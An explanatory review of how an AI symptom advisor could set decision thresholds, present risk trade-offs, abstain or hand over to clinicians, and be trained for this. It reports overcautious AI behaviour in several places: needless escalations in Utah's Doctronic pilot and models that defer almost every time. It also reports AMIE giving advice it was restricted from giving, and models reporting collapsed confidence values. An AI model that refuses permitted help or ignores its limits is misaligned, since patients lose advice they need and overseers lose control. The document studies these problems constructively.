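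Kerr and colleagues also advise against looking up a personal threshold on a population's curve. They construct an example of two groups with different predicted risks, one with a threshold of 40% and the other with a threshold of 60%. At 60%, the population's curve shows a net benefit of 0.134, but the model's net benefit in the group with that threshold is 0.191. At 40%, the two figures are 0.196 and 0.143. The same could happen with a symptom advisor if, for example, older users had both higher risks and higher thresholds. Its developers would then need a separate curve for each group.

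### Comparing models across a range of thresholds

When two models' curves cross, a developer may want one number that summarises the whole range. Averaging the net benefit gives one, but it assumes that a true positive is worth the same to everyone, which may not be true.

Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, compare decision curves with Brier curves, a type of cost curve from computer science. A Brier curve plots expected loss. If FN is the number of ill people the model fails to flag, the loss at threshold t is

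loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × FN / n + t × FP / n]

Net benefit equals the prevalence minus the Brier curve's loss / (2 × (1 − t)), so the same model does best on both curves at any given threshold t. The curves differ in scale because net benefit gives a true positive the value 1 at every threshold, while the Brier curve sets the costs of a miss and a false alarm to add up to 2.

In Millard and Flach's example, one model correctly classifies 10 more people out of 100 than another. At a 10% threshold, those 10 are ill people whom the other model missed, and at a 90% threshold they are healthy people whom it flagged. The loss falls by 0.18 in both cases, but net benefit rises by 0.10 at the 10% threshold and by 0.90 at the 90% threshold. Millard and Flach conclude that differences in loss, unlike differences in net benefit, can be compared across thresholds.

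That conclusion depends on the two costs having the same total for everyone. Two users may agree on how bad a wasted visit is but have ratios of 10:1 and 20:1, so the second has more at stake. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026) give the example of two groups of patients in *The continuous net benefit*. One group has a threshold of 10% and little to gain or lose from treatment, while the other has a threshold of 11% and faces a life-or-death decision. The model's performance matters more in the second group, but the thresholds don't show this.

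Their solution is to weight each threshold by its stakes. With TP and FP now standing for shares of the population, and B and C for the benefit and cost at each threshold,

continuous net benefit = ∫ w(t) × [TP(t) / t − FP(t) / (1 − t)] dt, where w(t) = 1 / (1/B + 1/C)

Since t = C / (B + C), the expression inside the integral simplifies to B × TP − C × FP. The measure therefore adds up the model's value over all the thresholds in use. If the thresholds belong to different people, the measure also weights each one by the share of people who have it.

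Suppose half of an advisor's users have a ratio of 9:1 and half have 19:1, and each half uses its own threshold in the worked example. If catching an illness is worth the same to everyone, the 19:1 half receives 55% of the total benefit. If a needless visit is equally bad for everyone, that half receives 72%, and a developer choosing between two models should give more weight to their performance at the 5% threshold. Someone has to decide which assumption is closer to the truth. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend using the measure in addition to decision curves. One choice of weights ranks models in the same order as the Brier score, which is based on the squared errors of the probabilities.

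Millard and Flach also suggest adding a line for the net benefit the model would have if it were perfectly calibrated. The gap between that line and the model's actual net benefit is how much recalibration alone could improve it. The added line would be especially useful for language models, given their calibration problems.

### What one user could see

None of these curves is suitable for the patient with an 8% risk. A slider that let this patient try every threshold would have only two different results, with the change at the break-even cost ratio of 11.5. The advisor can give that number in one sentence and use the rest of the display for consequences:

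| Among 100 people like you | If all see a doctor this week | If all wait two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Have a serious illness that a doctor finds this week | 8 | 0 |
| Have a serious illness that goes untreated for now | 0 | 8 |
| Make a visit that finds nothing serious | 92 | 0 |
| Are healthy and avoid a visit | 0 | 92 |

The advisor could say, "Seeing a doctor is the better choice if leaving one serious illness untreated for two weeks seems worse to you than about 12 unnecessary visits."

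The table assumes that the doctor would recognise all eight illnesses. If the doctor missed one, the visits would help only seven people, and the break-even ratio would rise to about 13. The display should also include the effect of a delay. If a delay would seriously harm only two of the eight, the choice is between 92 needless visits and serious harm to two people, or 46 needless visits for each person harmed.

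### Do people understand such displays?

There seem to be no trials of whether patients can read decision curves, and the best evidence on readers is about researchers. Capogrosso and Vickers found that researchers had interpreted their curves correctly in 92% of the articles checked, and concluded that the method is clear and intuitive. But those researchers had chosen to use it. Vickers and colleagues report that some speakers at scientific meetings have shown a decision curve and then admitted they didn't understand it. If a specialist can present one without understanding it, an advisor shouldn't show one to a worried patient.

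There is more evidence on displays of a single risk. Many experts recommend natural frequencies, such as "8 out of 100 people like you", and icon arrays, which show 100 small figures with the affected ones coloured in. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 review on explaining the risk of broken bones, recommends both and describes natural frequencies as consistently easier to understand than percentages.

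Much of the evidence for natural frequencies comes from asking people to calculate how likely a disease is after a positive test. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students got 7% of such problems right when they were given probabilities and 45% when they were given natural frequencies. More than half of the answers were still wrong with natural frequencies, and *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* reports an even lower usual success rate. An advisor does this calculation itself, so its users have only the easier task of understanding the result.

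For that easier task, it is uncertain whether "8 out of 100" works better than "8%". *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 218 findings from 99 articles on how people read single probabilities. Most of the evidence was weak or insufficient. Of the studies that compared percentages with rates such as 8 in 100, some favoured percentages, one favoured rates and another found no difference. Part of the disagreement with *Beyond Fracture Probability* is about terms, because Ancker and colleagues reserve "natural frequencies" for problems that involve updating a probability.

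The evidence for icon arrays is also mixed. In *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, 219 women read about survival after breast cancer treatment as text, a bar graph or an icon array. The share who answered all three questions about the main message correctly was 84% with text, 84% with the bar graph and 82% with the icon array. An advisor that does use icons may do better with ones that look like people, because Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that these help people remember the numbers better than blocks do.

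The evidence that presentation changes people's reactions is firmer. Ancker and colleagues found that describing the same outcomes as gains or losses strongly affects risky choices. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues) reports that a risk also seems different when it is written as "1 in X", when an icon array leaves out the unaffected people, or when an anecdote accompanies the number. An advisor that tells the 8% patient "one in every 12 or 13 visits finds something serious" is using the "1 in X" format, so it should also give the risk as 8 in 100 and show the 92 healthy people alongside the 8 who are ill.

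Odds are a poor way to show what a threshold means. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial with 329 participants, people found natural frequencies easier to understand than odds and likelihood ratios. They also thought the same test was more accurate when it was described with odds. A user may therefore learn little from "your break-even ratio is 11.5 to 1", even though the advisor needs that number internally.

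A plain table is easier to build and check than a display that lets users move a slider or watch the 100 figures change. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024) looked for evidence that interactive or animated graphics help communicate probability and found it insufficient (*Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*).

### Can a language model explain the trade-off?

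A language model could explain a complicated display and answer questions about it. Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) tried this with clinicians in *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*. They trained a conventional model on the records of 30,021 Swedish patients with heart failure, 22% of whom died within a year. Patients with a high predicted risk of death would be candidates for care at home instead of another hospital stay. A set of cost curves showed how each possible threshold would affect patients' quality of life and the health system. GPT-4.1 then answered four questions about each patient.

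A clinician who had helped develop the method rated the answers for 10 synthetic patients on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Question | Reliability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| How certain is the risk prediction? | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| How do I interpret the cost curves? | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| How can the uncertainty be reduced? | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| How can future risks be mitigated? | 2.6 | 1.7 |

GPT-4.1 was good at describing predictions but much worse at explaining trade-offs. Its answers about the cost curves lost marks because it speculated about quality of life and healthcare costs. Two outside specialists, in cardiology and emergency medicine, liked the explanations of risk but had mixed views of the curves. They found it hard to combine information about one patient with information about the population, and the same problem makes decision curves unsuitable for individuals. The study involved three clinicians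 and no patients, and it tested a model that is now old, so it can't show how well a current model would do.

Under the costs behind the curves, every patient should receive home care whatever the model predicts, which is a more serious problem. The clinicians on the project had agreed on these costs as an illustration. Home care improves quality of life by 1 point, with a penalty of 0.5 if the patient would have survived the year, so that patient is still better off by 0.5. For the health system, home care saves 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25, so a false positive also saves money. This breaks Elkan's condition that a wrong decision must cost more than the right one. Yu and colleagues set the model's threshold at 25%, using an accuracy score that leaves out costs.

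Even a clear explanation of the curves could not have corrected that. A developer should put the costs through the four-cost formula before showing the results. Ordinary code should also calculate all the numbers in the display, so the language model only has to put them into words and doesn't need to invent consequences.

### Who should carry the burden of choosing?

Someone who asks whether to see a doctor usually wants an answer, and a table of outcomes leaves them to decide for themselves. Vickers and colleagues remark that a predicted risk of 40% is useless for a decision if nobody knows whether 40% is high or low, and the same is true of 8 in 100. People who are ill, tired or bad with numbers will find the choice hardest. Because wording affects choices so strongly, a display without a recommendation may also steer people in a direction nobody chose.

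The advisor can avoid most of this by opening with a recommendation based on a stated default ratio and putting the table after it. Users who don't want to choose can stop after the recommendation, and users who disagree can see what to change.

A default is also less of a compromise than it may seem. In the worked example, using a 10% cut-off for someone with a ratio of 19:1, whose own cut-off would be 5%, loses the equivalent of only 1.5 true positives per 1,000 people. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found a similar result in data from a long-running American heart study. They assumed that people's thresholds for taking a statin varied around 12%. A model that gave everyone their exact risk had a net benefit of 7.2 true positives per 100 people, compared with 7.1 for a version that only labelled them as high or low risk.

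The loss grows for people whose values are far from the default. For someone with a ratio of 50:1, a 10% cut-off loses the equivalent of at least 8 true positives per 1,000 people in the worked example. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues assumed that most thresholds lay between about 6% and 21%, or ratios of roughly 15:1 to 4:1, but surveys of patients suggest a much wider spread. The display is therefore mainly for a minority with unusual values, whom the advisor can't identify in advance. It should be prominent whenever the advice is to wait and the break-even ratio is within the plausible range, because cautious users can't object to a threshold they haven't been shown.

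A default may still have too much influence. Many users will accept the first line without reading further, including some whose values would have led them to choose the opposite. For symptom advice, nobody seems to have compared a recommendation alone with a recommendation and a display. The advisor can leave the table out when every plausible cost ratio leads to the same advice. It should also leave the table out in an emergency, when reading it would delay the call for help.

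## When should the advisor abstain or hand over to a clinician?

An advisor that doesn't know the costs can also decline to choose. It abstains when it recommends neither acting nor waiting, and it hands over when it also passes the decision to a named person, usually a clinician. The patient with an 8% risk will get advice from somebody after a handover, but may get none if the advisor only abstains.

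### An uncertain probability or unknown costs

An advisor may want to abstain because it doesn't trust its probability estimate, perhaps after a vague description from the patient. Or it may trust its estimate of 8% but not know whether this patient thinks a miss is 5 or 50 times as bad as a false alarm. An examination or a blood test can improve the estimate but won't show how the patient weighs the two errors. Even so, a result that moved the risk to 1% or 60% would probably make that weighing unimportant.

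Suppose a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and the patient is equally likely to belong to a group with a 2% risk or a group with a 14% risk. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.80 from waiting and 0.92 from sending the patient for tests, the same as if everyone's risk were 8%. A clinician who can tell the groups apart would advise the first group to wait, with an expected loss of 0.20, and send the second for tests, with an expected loss of 0.86. The average expected loss falls from 0.80 to 0.53, so the handover is worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than 0.27.

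If the 8% is reliable and only the costs are unknown, a clinician has much less to add. Either the advisor or the clinician could ask what the patient prefers, and the answer is worth the same 0.16 of a false alarm whoever asks, but having the clinician ask also takes up the clinician's time. Unknown costs alone are therefore a poor reason to hand over, unless the patient would rather discuss them with a person.

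### The three-action rule

Handing over is an alternative to acting and waiting, so it needs its own cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits this approach to Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may refuse to classify a case. The system should refuse when the expected cost of its best answer is higher than the cost of refusing.

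Let a false positive cost 1, a miss k and a handover d, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. For a person with probability p, the expected costs are

- acting: 1 − p
- waiting: k × p
- handing over: d

Handing over is the cheapest option when d is below both of the other costs, which means

d / k < p < 1 − d

With k = 10 and d = 0.5, the advisor should hand over everyone between 5% and 50%, tell people below 5% to wait, and tell people above 50% to act. For the 8% patient, handing over costs 0.5, compared with 0.80 for waiting and 0.92 for acting.

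A higher handover cost narrows the range from both ends. The ends meet when d / k = 1 − d, or d = k / (k + 1), which is about 0.91 when k is 10. If a handover costs more than that, it isn't worthwhile for anyone. This limit is the expected cost of either action for a person exactly at the ordinary threshold, who has the most to gain from a third option.

The table shows the handover range for different costs and what the 8% patient should hear.

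| Cost of a miss (k) | Handover costs 0.3 | Handover costs 0.5 | Handover costs 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% to 70%: hand over | 10% to 50%: wait | No range: wait |
| 10 | 3% to 70%: hand over | 5% to 50%: hand over | No range: wait |
| 20 | 1.5% to 70%: hand over | 2.5% to 50%: hand over | 4.75% to 5%: act |

Abstaining therefore still requires a value judgement, because the advisor needs the cost of a handover as well as the cost of a miss. A developer who sets the range by instinct implicitly chooses both, since the handover cost d is one minus the upper end of the range, and the miss cost k is d divided by the lower end. Some of the models that Yamin and colleagues tested deferred almost every time when nobody stated costs, as if the cost of a handover were close to zero.

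In symptom advice, the recommended action is often to see a doctor. If a handover also meant an ordinary appointment, it would burden a healthy person as much as a false alarm does, so d would be 1 and the handover range would disappear. A handover makes sense here only if it is less of a burden than a visit, such as a call from a nurse or a doctor's review of a written summary.

Chow's rule also assumes accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate refusal threshold for each class. An advisor's developers could apply this by using local cases to set the two ends of the range separately. If the model overstates low risks but estimates high ones accurately, only the lower end needs to move.

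### Learning when the clinician would do better

A single value of d treats every handover alike, but clinicians are better at some problems than others. Suppose a review costs 0.2 of a false alarm in time and delay, and the clinician misses 10% of ill people and refers 20% of healthy ones. At k = 10, handing over the 8% patient costs

0.2 + 0.10 × 10 × 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.92 = 0.46

If the complaint were so vague that the clinician missed half of the ill people, the cost would rise to 0.78, only slightly below the 0.80 for telling the patient to wait.

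Researchers call the problem of estimating such differences from data "learning to defer". In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) use past cases for which they know the right answer and the expert's decision. They train a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should handle each case. Their method treats "defer" as one more answer and rewards it during training on the cases that the expert got right. The system can then learn to keep a case it is unsure about if the expert tends to do even worse on similar cases.

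Mozannar and Sontag proved that their training objective is consistent, which roughly means that it leads to the best division of cases given enough data and a flexible enough model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes extensions to several experts, which could let an advisor choose among a nurse, a family doctor and a specialist. It also points out that training with the earlier objectives may not produce a perfect division of cases, even when the kind of model being trained is capable of one.

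Learning to defer doesn't supply the missing cost ratio either. If the training objective counts all errors equally, the system will defer as though a miss were no worse than a false alarm. If the developers use a senior doctor's decisions as the right answers, that doctor's cost ratio becomes the standard for every patient.

### What happens to a user who gets no advice?

Nobody seems to have measured what people do after a medical chatbot declines to advise them. Some will presumably find a doctor, but waiting takes no effort, so people with no clinician available will probably wait. If an advisor abstains for everyone whose risk is between 5% and 50%, and they all wait, the effect is the same as a threshold of 50%. Even if the developers assumed that a miss was 10 times as bad as a false alarm, their users would get the same results as if the two were equally bad.

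Abstaining does the most harm near the top of the range. At k = 10, a person with a 40% risk faces an expected loss of 0.6 from seeing a doctor and 4 from waiting. If three in four such people wait after getting no advice, the average loss is 3.15, more than five times the loss if they all went. For people with an 8% risk, abstaining does little harm because seeing a doctor and waiting are nearly equally good.

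A stock line such as "please consult a professional" doesn't solve this. If the advisor attaches it to every answer, it gives users no information about their own case, and they will learn to skip it.

Before abstaining, the advisor should ask whether the user can reach a clinician and how soon. For someone with a free nurse line, d might be 0.3. For someone who would have to take a day off work and pay for the appointment, d could easily exceed 0.91, in which case the advisor should go back to choosing between acting and waiting. At k = 10, it would tell the person at 40% to see a doctor despite the expense, and tell the person at 8% to wait and explain which new symptoms should change that.

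### Emergencies

The rule so far assumes that a handover costs the same whether or not the person is ill. In an emergency, the delay mainly hurts the ill. If w is the extra harm that the delay does to an ill person, the expected cost of handing over becomes d + p × w, and handing over is best when

d / (k − w) < p < (1 − d) / (1 + w)

Suppose that for someone with chest pain, a missed illness does 100 units of harm and a needless trip to hospital does 1. If a handover to a clinician does 0.5 units and the delay does no harm, handing over is the best choice when the risk of illness is between 0.5% and 50%. If waiting a few hours for the clinician's reply does an ill person another 30 units of harm, that range shrinks to between 0.7% and 1.6%. At an 8% risk, the expected harm would then be 2.9 units from handing over and 0.92 from going straight to hospital. The advisor should tell this person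 to call an ambulance or go to the emergency department, and keep handovers for people who can safely wait.

Developers can write fixed rules for some of these cases. In one of Utah's pilots, a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce says the system must immediately send a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person. Such rules protect only the patients whose danger the system detects, and ChatGPT Health's crisis banner often failed to appear for suicidal users. The clinician also has to be available immediately, because a suicidal patient can't safely wait until the next day.

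### Leaving the decision to a physician

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE designed to abstain on every case. It interviewed patients but was not allowed to give them a diagnosis or a recommendation. A second AI agent checked each reply and rewrote any that contained individual advice. The system then drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician could edit both and send the message, or arrange a follow-up consultation instead.

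The researchers tried this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions.

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations with no individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Drafts that the overseeing physician sent, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
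| Most likely diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |

Even with a dedicated checker, AMIE gave some advice in one in ten consultations. Advice is hard to withhold when patients ask what is wrong with them, and the early-career physicians withheld it less often than AMIE did.

Overseeing AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. If a false alarm led to one full consultation and only time counted, d would be about 0.6. At k = 10, the advisor should then hand over people whose risk is between 6% and 40%, including the patient at 8%.

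The physicians' edits didn't improve the diagnosis in 93% of AMIE's scenarios, and they made it worse in 22%. The physicians often edited both human and AI drafts to add a step up to more urgent care, so they seem to have had a lower threshold for urgency than whoever wrote the draft. Independent raters approved of the final decision in only half of AMIE's cases. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians, since they don't normally work this way.

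*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with real patients, in which 100 adults talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit at a Boston clinic. In this trial AMIE did mention possible diagnoses, as points to raise with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety. The clinic's staff had already screened out emergencies, and the trial excluded mental health complaints, so the result applies to people for whom a delay was fairly safe.

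AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases. Raters who didn't know who had written each management plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the doctors', but judged the doctors' more practical and better value for money. A clinician knows which tests their clinic can do this week, which affects the cost of a false alarm. That knowledge is one of the better reasons to hand over.

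### Loosening the review in stages

Utah is testing how much of this review an AI system needs. In 2026 Nolla Health launched a one-year pilot there that offers adults prescriptions for acne without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages:

| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
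| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | The rest of the year | Reviews a sample each week |

Only the first stage is a handover. From the second stage on, the AI decides and the physician can only correct the decision afterwards. The system chooses only from a list of approved creams and other topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

The three-action rule helps explain why looser review could be reasonable here. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, so a physician would have to review at least 25 prescriptions, on average, to change one. Approval in advance is worthwhile only if the harm prevented by the average change outweighs the burden of those reviews. That is doubtful for a cream that might irritate the skin, but would easily be true for a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding.

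The first stage is too small to reveal rare mistakes. If 1 prescription in 100 were seriously wrong, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients. A first stage without serious mistakes is therefore decent evidence that the system doesn't make them frequently, but the narrow list of treatments has to protect patients from the rare ones.

### How often do systems hand over needlessly?

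The only public measurement of how often an AI advisor is overly cautious seems to come from an older Utah pilot, in which Doctronic has used AI to process prescription renewal requests since January 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. When the system recommended renewal, they agreed 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information.

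Out of 1,000 requests, that makes about 87 needless escalations and 65 renewals that the reviewing physician wanted to check further. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals, so the 65 drops to about 22 if we count only renewals that neither would approve. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, but the state has started an independent review. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, so some of the apparent over-caution is ordinary disagreement between doctors.

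Utah's AI office called over-caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, while Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more. Either could be right, depending on how many extra bad renewals the system would approve for each needless escalation it avoided. The published results don't include that figure.

These escalations were also unusually harmless. Patients got a telehealth appointment when the AI declined to recommend renewal, according to Human Progress. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also required a practitioner to authorise every request in this phase. A general chatbot that was too cautious 31% of the time could not offer its users an appointment.

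### Does the clinician know what the patient wants?

The usual case for handing over is that a clinician is accountable and knows the patient. Accountability is an advantage, but a company can also carry some of it. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford criticised the Doctronic contract as unclear about who is responsible for injuries. Nolla's later contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by its AI's outputs. A patient can then seek compensation even if no physician approved the prescription.

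Clinicians' knowledge of the patient varies more. A family doctor of twenty years may know that someone dreads hospitals or never comes back when told to. But patients in the Boston trial often didn't see a doctor who knew them that well, because whoever was free took the urgent appointments. A physician who oversees an AI by reading its notes may never meet the patient. The notes in the study by Vedadi and colleagues covered symptoms, history, findings and plans, but had no set section for how the patient weighs a miss against a false alarm.

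A clinician who doesn't ask for the patient's cost ratio will use their own. In the bowel scan survey by Boone and colleagues, patients accepted more than three times as many false alarms per extra cancer found as health professionals did. If the 8% patient has a ratio of 20:1 and the doctor assumes 10:1, the doctor will advise waiting when the patient should go. The handover then takes up the doctor's time only to replace the advisor's unstated default with the doctor's.

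The advisor can prevent this by asking about the trade-off before it hands over and putting the answer at the top of the summary, such as "The patient's risk is about 8%. They would rather make 20 needless visits than leave one serious illness untreated." It should also give the patient a copy of this note to take along, because in 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors completed in the Boston trial, the doctor hadn't had a chance to read the AI's summary before the visit.

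## How could each option be trained?

All four options need skills that language models don't reliably have, such as checking whether a guideline applies or noticing when a user hasn't stated a preference. Developers can train for these skills, but ordinary training tends to give a model one fixed threshold that nobody wrote down.

### How training builds in a threshold

A model trained on physicians' answers also learns their cost ratio. If the physicians think a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the model learns to send the patient with an 8% risk to the doctor. But the ratio is never stated, because the training data contains only symptoms and advice.

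Many models also learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the standard form of this training combines the preferences of people with different values using a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time a rater ranks it above another answer. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters think the 8% patient should wait, with a family doctor as their second choice and the emergency department last. The other 40 put the family doctor first, the emergency department second and waiting last. Waiting gets 120 points, the family doctor 140 and the emergency department 40. The model therefore learns to recommend the family doctor, although waiting would have won 60 to 40 if the raters had compared only those two answers. The threshold can thus depend on which other answers the developers included. *Open Problems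 in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every method of this kind implies a collective decision rule, so none is neutral between values.

Training a model on tests with an answer key usually doesn't reward it for asking for a missing cost ratio. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know" or a request for clarification, so a guess can only help the score. Scoring by accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

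Models still abstain sometimes, at thresholds nobody seems to have chosen. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, with no instruction about when to abstain, tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 39%. That threshold suits someone who loses about 0.6 points for a wrong answer for every point they gain for a right one, and it would be far too low for most medical questions.

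### Training the probability without choosing a threshold

Developers can avoid building in a cost ratio by training the advisor to estimate probabilities and applying the costs afterwards. The training then has to reward probabilities that work well at many thresholds.

Suppose the developers pick a threshold t at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A false positive costs t and a miss costs 1 − t, which makes t the correct threshold. The model reports a probability q, and the rule is to act if q is at least t. If the person is ill, the rule misses them whenever t is above q, so the average loss is

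∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − q)² / 2

If the person is healthy, the rule raises a false alarm whenever t is at or below q, and the average loss is

∫ from 0 to q of t dt = q² / 2

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where illness counts as 1 and health as 0. The squared difference is (1 − q)² for an ill person and q² for a healthy one, so the expected loss is exactly half the Brier score. Flores and colleagues trace this result to a 1966 paper. They omit the half when stating the result but include it in their proof.

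If the true risk is p, the expected loss becomes

[(q − p)² + p × (1 − p)] / 2

The model's expected loss is smallest when the risk it reports, q, equals the true risk, p. For a patient with an 8% risk, reporting 8% gives an expected loss of 0.037, and reporting 30% gives 0.061.

The ordinary Brier score spends much of its weight on thresholds that hardly matter for symptom advice. Half of them are above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Only 15% of the weight falls between 2% and 17%, the range of thresholds for cost ratios from 50:1 to 5:1. Flores and colleagues derive a version that averages the loss only over thresholds between two limits, a and b. With the missing half restored, it is the average over all patients of

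[(y − clip(q))² − (y − clip(y))²] / (2 × (b − a))

Here y is 1 for an ill person and 0 for a healthy one, and "clip" replaces any value below a with a and any value above b with b. If a is 2% and b is 17%, reports of 40% and 90% get the same score, because both lead to the same advice at every threshold in that range.

The same feature leaves errors outside the range uncorrected. A model could report 0.1% for everyone whose risk is 1.5% without being penalized. Its advice would still be right for ratios up to 50:1, but users would see the wrong number, and someone with a ratio of 99:1 would get the wrong advice. Adding a little of the ordinary Brier score would fix this. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves a matching result for rewards that train a model to state its confidence. If the reward is averaged over thresholds,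 the model can't gain by misreporting its confidence, and this guarantee is stricter when every threshold has some weight.

Developers must also decide how to spread the weight within the range. Treating all thresholds from 2% to 17% as equally likely puts half the weight on ratios below about 10:1. The bounded log loss, which Flores and colleagues also derive, spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of the ratio, so half of it falls above about 16:1. The second choice seems better for an advisor meant to serve cautious users well.

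The choice of threshold limits can change which model looks best. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk for decisions about a preventive drug, where experts have suggested thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. One model, which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had by far the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the other three). But when the score covered only thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, that model's loss was about 18% lower than the others'. This result comes from one dataset, and the study used the bounded score only to evaluate the models, so using it to train a symptom advisor is still a proposal.

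Developers need to know which patients turned out to be ill, whichever score they use. If the data records only whether a physician referred the patient, the model will learn the physician's threshold.

The model could also learn to report only a few safe numbers. He, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that a model trained with a Brier-type reward stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points. A symptom advisor that did the same would have only one value, 10%, to report between 2% and 17%. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) trained three copies of a small model to report better-calibrated confidence, and two of them stated 29% for about 99% of their answers. Developers could discourage this by training the model on pairs of cases that differ in one symptom, with true risks of perhaps 2%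 and 8%, and rewarding it for telling them apart.

### Teaching a model to use costs and notice missing ones

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues tested whether small models can learn to turn a good probability into the right action. They took 10 cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as hospital readmission, credit risk and machine failure, and rewrote them as prose. They first asked each model for the probability five times, without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers. Then they added five pairs of costs, which gave thresholds of 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% and 91%, and presented each pair in eight ways, for example as an insurance premium, a bet or a plain ratio.

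The six models came from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families and had 2 to 12 billion parameters. Each training answer combined the model's own earlier probability with the action that followed from it under the stated costs. The true outcome was never a target, so training could make a model more consistent but not better at predicting.

Before training, when the models answered without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Their probabilities also moved by 16 to 24 percentage points when costs appeared, after allowing for random variation. Fine-tuning on short answers reduced this shift to between 2 and 12 points and made every model's decisions more consistent. Even without training, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models contradicted their stated probabilities in only 5% to 8% of decisions when they reasoned first. After training,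 this fell below 2% for framings they had already seen.

The training transferred well to new subjects but less well to new framings. When trained on short answers, five of the six models had error rates on unfamiliar subjects within 3 percentage points of their rates on familiar ones. But when the training left out a class of framings, such as bets and trades, models trained on short answers still got 16% to 43% of decisions in that class wrong. Three of the models trained to reason did worse on unfamiliar classes than they had before training. A developer who trains a model on statements like "a miss is 10 times as bad" therefore can't assume that it will correctly interpret "I'd hate to waste the doctor's time".

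In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from half of the cases. They replaced each missing cost with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about how long an intervention takes. The model had to report which costs, if any, were missing and decide only when it had both.

| System | Correct about which costs were missing | Also correct in its decisions |
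|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, short answer | 11–43% | 30% at most |
| One fine-tuned model, short answer | 93–99.7% for five models, 85% for the sixth | 78–94% |
| Two fine-tuned models in sequence | Same as above | 88–99% for five models |

Half of the cases included both costs, so a model that always answered that both were given would have been right 50% of the time. The untrained models scored below 50% when they answered directly, although reasoning or a worked example helped the larger ones.

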